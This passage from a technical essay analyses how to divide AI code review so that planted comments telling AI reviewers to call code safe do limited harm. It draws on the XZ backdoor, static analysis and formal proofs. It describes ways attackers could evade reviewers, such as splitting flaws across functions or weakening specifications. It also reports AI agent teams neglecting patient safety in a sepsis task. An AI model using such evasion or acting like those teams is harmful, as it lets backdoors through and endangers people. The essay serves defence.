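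Reviewing the full current version before each release would re-examine the earlier changes. Isolated review can do the same if the system keeps the reviewers' conditional reports and recombines them whenever a component changes. A report from June 2023 that was harmless at the time could then become important in February 2024. Discarding it after the first review would help the attacker, however many reviewers took part.

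This doesn't help if the last piece is outside the project. XZ's developers didn't control how distributions connected OpenSSH to systemd, and a distribution could add such a connection after the XZ review finished. Someone has to review the assembled system as well as each project in it.

### Behaviour that breaks no stated rule

The XZ backdoor broke the obvious rule that nobody should be able to run commands on a server without logging in. But that rule applies to OpenSSH, and a reviewer of XZ, a compression library, would have had little reason to check it. A more useful rule for XZ would have been that the library must not change how other programs' functions work, but someone would have had to think of that rule before a tool could enforce it.

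XZ's build tests whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. In late February 2024, Jia Tan also added a stray character that made this test always fail, so the build left the protection out. The build would produce the same outcome on a system without Landlock, so a tool that checked only whether the build had followed its instructions would find nothing wrong.

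Reviewing each component separately wouldn't have hidden this flaw, because the stray character was visible in a single file. A reviewer of the whole program could have missed it just as easily, and would also have needed to know that the protection was supposed to be there. When the harm depends on an unwritten policy, seeing more code helps reviewers only if they can infer the policy from it.

### Limits that no reviewer can escape

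Reading source code can't reveal a backdoor added by the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into new versions of itself, so the backdoor survives even if the compiler's published source code is clean. Malka acknowledges that comparing builds has a similar limit, because the suspect copy of XZ could in theory corrupt the second build and make the two libraries match. Malka considers this extremely difficult, but reviewers couldn't rule it out from the source code, whether they read one component or the whole program.

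The other limit is mathematical. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether a particular event, such as hidden code running, will ever happen, even with access to the whole program. The first section showed this for division by zero.

A sound tool raises an alarm whenever it can't decide whether code is safe, so the mathematical limit on what it can decide leads to false alarms, not missed backdoors. An attacker can exploit this only if people ignore the alarms. A project could instead require developers to rewrite any code the tool can't clear, though this would mean rejecting some honest work.

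## Which ways of dividing review limit injections and still cover the whole program?

The table compares five ways of reviewing a hypothetical program of 200 files, one of which contains a comment telling AI reviewers to report the code as safe. Each file calls functions in four others, none of which call it back, so there are 800 links. A file has eight neighbours on average, made up of the four it calls and an average of four that call it.

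| Design | Model reviews | What the comment reaches | Cross-file flaws it can find | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated verdicts | 200 | One review | None reliably, unless reviewers assume the worst | Very many if reviewers assume the worst |
| Isolated reviewers with program-computed summaries | 200, plus a run of the tool | One review | The kinds the tool can describe | Some, where the tool is imprecise |
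| Isolated reviewers with model-written summaries | 400 | Two reviews, and about eight more through the summary | Any kind the summaries mention | Some, where summaries are wrong or vague |
| Reviewers assigned to linked pairs | 800 | Eight reviews on average | Those that two linked files contain | Some, where the answer depends on a third file |
| Isolated review plus a whole-program reviewer | 201 | Two reviews, one of them covering everything | Any that the whole-program reviewer notices | Those of both reviews |

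When reviewers judge each file in isolation, the comment can hide a flaw only in its own file, but the review misses flaws like the overflow in the program with functions A, B and C.

Summaries computed by a program fix this problem for the properties a tool can calculate. The reviewer of C learns that up to 258 bytes can arrive, regardless of any comment in A. A comment can still hide a flaw in its own file if the model is the only check for that kind of flaw.

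Model-written summaries can cover more kinds of flaw, because a model can write that a function relies on its caller to check permissions. They need 400 reviews because a model reviews each file twice, first to summarise it and then to judge it using its neighbours' summaries. A false summary of a hostile file can mislead the reviewers of all eight neighbours. If reviewers also base their own summaries on the ones they receive, the false information can spread from the four files that call the hostile file to up to 16 more that call those four.

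The designs also differ in how much code reviewers must reread after a change. If a developer edits one file, an isolated reviewer rereads that file and pair reviewers reread about eight pairs, but a whole-program reviewer may have to reread all 200 files. Conventional tools show a similar difference. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Infer takes about 15 minutes on average to check a change, while a run on a whole app can take more than an hour.

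### Pairs and larger groups

A reviewer who reads two files together needs no summary of either. But reviewing every pair of 200 files takes 200 × 199 / 2 reviews, and reviewing every group of three takes 200 × 199 × 198 / 6. Reviewing only linked files is far cheaper:

| What each reviewer reads | Reviews | Reviews that include the hostile file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One file | 200 | 1 |
| Two linked files | 800 | 8 |
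| Three files joined by links | 5,600 | 84 |
| Any two files | 19,900 | 199 |
| Any three files | 1,313,400 | 19,701 |

The figures for linked groups assume that every file has eight neighbours and that no three files are all linked to each other. In real programs, links are less evenly distributed. If all 199 other files call one logging file, a comment in that file reaches 199 pair reviews, as many as if the system reviewed every possible pair.

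Although the comment reaches eight reviews, it can hide only flaws that involve the file it is in. Suppose that file is X, and its neighbour Y contains a flaw of its own. The comment might fool the reviewer who reads both files, but about seven other reviewers read Y without X, and a report from any one of them is enough. The comment can also provoke false alarms in all eight reviews.

Another option is to give each reviewer one file and the four files it calls. This covers the same 800 links in 200 reviews and cuts the total reading from 1,600 files for the pairs to 1,000, counting repeats. However, the comment then appears in reviews with up to 20 other files instead of eight.

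Pair reviews catch flaws that lie entirely within two linked files, such as the page handler and database layer each relying on the other to check permissions. They can miss flaws that depend on three files. Suppose A, B and C are in separate files, each pair gets a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and the combining step accepts the program if all three verdicts are "safe".

| Pair | What its reviewer sees | A safe program with the same pair |
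| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Messages of up to 250 bytes grow to 258 | C's buffer holds 512 bytes |
| B and C | An 8-byte header and a 256-byte buffer | A's limit is 248 bytes |
| A and C | A 250-byte limit and a 256-byte buffer | B's header is 4 bytes |

A review that accepts all three safe programs must return "safe" for all three pairs, so it also accepts the flawed program, which contains exactly those pairs. The pair of A and C looks reassuring because 250 bytes fit in the buffer.

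Larger groups have the same weakness. If B's 8 added bytes are split between two functions that add 4 each, every group of three passes review. An attacker who knows the group size can defeat a review that returns only verdicts by splitting the flaw across one more function than a group holds. Reviewers can avoid this by reporting conditions, such as "C overflows if B receives more than 248 bytes", which a combining step can compare with A's limit.

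Pair reviews also miss flaws between files that aren't listed as linked. A list of only function calls would leave out both the shared counter in the RacerD example and the XZ build script's use of test files.

### A coarse pass, precise checks and repeated exchange

Program analysts rarely choose just one of these methods for a very large program because, as Cousot and Cousot explain in *Compositional Separate Modular Static Analysis of Programs by Abstract Interpretation*, more precise analyses take longer and handle less code. When they wrote, tools could analyse over 1.4 million lines in seconds or minutes with very low precision, or over 120,000 lines in hours or days with much higher precision. The most detailed analyses couldn't handle more than a few hundred lines. They recommend using precise methods on small parts and faster, less precise ones on the whole program.

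A combined analysis starts with a coarse pass over the whole program to find which parts can affect each other. Without this pass, a tool that finds a write to an unknown address has to assume that any data in the program might have changed. The tool then analyses each part precisely and in parallel, starting from the coarse results for the other parts. It repeats the precise analysis using each part's new results to analyse the others. As the earlier example with A, B and C showed, each round can remove false alarms, and stopping early causes no misses.

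Cousot and Cousot add several refinements that would help with AI review. The tool can use a more precise method in later rounds, so a system could save the checks that take the most compute for alarms that remain after the first round. The tool can also assume that a missing part might do anything, then replace that assumption when the part becomes available. A reviewer of XZ could have made this assumption about the unknown programs that load its library.

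The parts can also be clusters of closely connected code, which a tool can find using the coarse pass. If the 200 files formed 40 clusters of five, each reviewer would see the interactions within one cluster, and summaries would only need to describe the links between clusters. However, a planted comment would be read by a reviewer responsible for five files instead of one.

Stopping early is safe only if the information the parts exchange is true, which isn't guaranteed when models supply it. One solution is to let models raise alarms but not dismiss them. If a model falsely reported that A never passes on more than 240 bytes, the alarm about C would remain unless a conventional tool confirmed that limit, but the tool would calculate the correct limit, 250 bytes.

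Under this rule, a human would have to judge more false alarms, because a model's reason for dismissing an alarm will sometimes be correct but impossible to confirm with a tool.

### What conventional tools can and cannot do

A conventional tool can do much of this combining without a language model. It can work out which functions call which, trace tainted data, calculate ranges, substitute one summary into another and confirm that every file received a verdict. It doesn't treat comments as instructions in any of these steps.

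A tool can also extract the links between larger components. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai, 2026) describes SPADE, a program that reads a project's build and test files and maps its components, tests and outside packages. SPADE always produces the same map for the same project.

Three commercial coding agents answered 30 questions about the structure of each of eight projects, with and without a map of the project. On average, the map raised their scores by a relative 12.2% and cut their time by 53.9%. The maps averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the longest had about 15,000, so a system could give each reviewer the whole map. However, seven of the eight projects were artificial, and the questions didn't cover vulnerabilities.

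Such a map is only a starting point for review, because it shows which components a build combines but not how data moves inside them. SPADE can automatically map only projects that use CMake, a common build system, and the researchers wrote the other maps by hand. They warn that projects with many custom build scripts are especially hard to map, and the XZ attacker hid the trigger in a build script.

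When SPADE can't recover some information, it either marks the field as unknown or leaves out the component or link. Leaving out a link is reasonable for a coding assistant but dangerous for review, because two files with no recorded link never get a pair review. For analysis, Cousot and Cousot suggest overestimating the links instead when some are unknown. If that doubled the links in the example program, the number of pair reviews would rise from 800 to 1,600.

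An attacker can also exploit a tool without giving it instructions in English. SPADE runs CMake on the project, and CMake build files can run their own commands, so the system should run CMake in a sandbox that keeps those commands away from anything valuable.

The names in the map are another risk, because the attacker may have chosen them and the reviewers will read them. Replacing names with numbers would remove that text but might make the map less useful. When Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai replaced many names and paths with very short codes to save space, the map became harder for the agents to interpret and their scores fell.

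Tools also can't express every property that matters, such as an unwritten policy on who may publish which draft. To catch flaws that break such policies, the system needs a model or a human who understands the program's purpose, and a model that learns this purpose by reading the code is exposed to planted text.

### Making someone responsible for the whole

Dividing a task can also change how models behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided a programming task among eight coding agents.

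In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. So a model's gap on one task doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

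The agents in these teams shared a workspace, and every coder could have run the finished program. Yet in the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across models, differences in whether any agent did these three things statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The link was weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

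Srinivasan and colleagues found that having separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager approve each piece of work did not reliably close the gap, even when the prompts told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the complete program and free to change any file, helped more. So did having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work.

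| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team in sepsis cases caught |
| --- | --- |
| Safety specification | 15 percentage points |
| Single agent | 24 percentage points |
| Safety lead | 26 percentage points |
| Both measures | 32 percentage points |

These figures adjust for which model the agents used. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task. The specification didn't make agents test the whole program more often, so it seems to have made them more cautious in their own work.

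The study is indirect evidence about code review, because its agents were all Claude models building programs, and nobody planted instructions. But isolated reviewers seem even more likely than those agents to leave the whole program unchecked, because they can't run or read it. Some part of the system needs to be explicitly assigned to decide whether the assembled program is safe.

Copying the safety lead directly would undo much of the isolation, because a lead that reads every file also reads every planted comment. A safer design would let the lead raise objections and ask for more checks, but not overrule another reviewer's finding. The specification is easier to protect, because the project's owners can write it before any model reads the submitted code and give the same text to every reviewer. It could state, for example, that a compression library must not change how other programs'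 functions work.

### Cheaper proofs and the cost of interfaces

A specification for the whole program doesn't define what each file must guarantee to the files it interacts with. Precise interfaces would, but people have long objected that writing and checking them takes too much expert work. The same objection applies to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification has been "too expensive for almost everyone".

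Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that weakens this objection. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests.

The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to a library. A fuzz test can reveal a crash only on an input it tries, but Claude proved that 239 such programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also patched bugs it found during the project, which took a few weeks.

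The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A small conventional program checks every step, so nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject any invalid proof.

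Machine-checked proofs also help against prompt injection. A planted comment might lead a model to give up or attempt the wrong proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one. No comment could help Claude prove that the program with A, B and C never writes past its buffer, because that claim is false. A proof can therefore justify dismissing another reviewer's alarm, though a model's statement should not.

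The project is still only indirect evidence of how much work interfaces take, because each proof covers a complete compiled program rather than a component with unknown neighbours. The programs also all had to meet much the same requirement, to finish without crashing, whereas interfaces differ from file to file. B, for example, must pass on no more than 256 bytes.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They write for a company that sells verification, but their point also follows from how proofs work, because a checker confirms that the proof matches the specification, not that the specification is any good.

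An attacker could therefore target the specification instead of the proof. If the specification comes from a fuzz test that never sends messages longer than 100 bytes, the proof can be valid even though the code still contains the overflow. Jia Tan's request to OSS-Fuzz weakened the testing of XZ in a similar way. Reviewers should get the specification from someone who can't change the code under review.

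The proofs also depend on a model of the program's environment. According to EconoTimes, they assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux on one type of processor. They don't rule out races between threads or flaws that the fuzz tests can't reach. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the library ran on and that the proof didn't cover.

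### The case for one whole-program reviewer

A single strong reviewer with access to everything might do better than all these complicated arrangements. It needs no map of links or summary format, and nobody has to choose in advance which properties matter. It can notice that a build script reads a test file even if no one thought to record such links. The strongest models also resist most known injections.

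Models with broad access also find many real flaws. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and found 90.8% were real. But Anthropic's published method used many agents, each focused on one file, so the result is better evidence for broad access than for a single reviewer.

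Even when most of the findings that models report are real, that doesn't show how many flaws they missed. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed and the company found while formally verifying parts of the Monad blockchain. Cloudflare's single agent also covered very little of a large repository in one session. When a whole-program reviewer reports nothing, readers can't tell which interactions it considered. A system that assigns every link between components to a reviewer can at least detect when a link hasn't been reviewed.

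A single comment that an attacker had tested privately until it worked could also make a whole-program reviewer overlook flaws anywhere in the program.

These are reasons not to rely on a whole-program reviewer alone, but they don't justify leaving it out. If a real flaw reported by either kind of reviewer is enough to reject the program, and neither can cancel the other's findings, adding a whole-program reviewer can't make the system miss more. Suppose it notices 60% of the cross-file flaws that isolated reviewers miss, and a planted comment fools it 10% of the time. It would catch 54% of those flaws. If an attacker wrote a comment that fooled it 90% of the time, it would catch only 6%, but the isolated reviewers' findings would still count.

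The drawback is that there are more reports to check, and most of those from Mythos Preview had received no outside review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions when a system repeatedly asks for confirmation.

Whether developers fix a bug also depends on how it is reported. Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the bugs that Infer listed nightly, but over 70% of those it reported as comments on changes during code review. Developers could likewise leave most findings unfixed if a whole-program reviewer produced a long list once a month, so it would help to attach each finding to the change that introduced the flaw.
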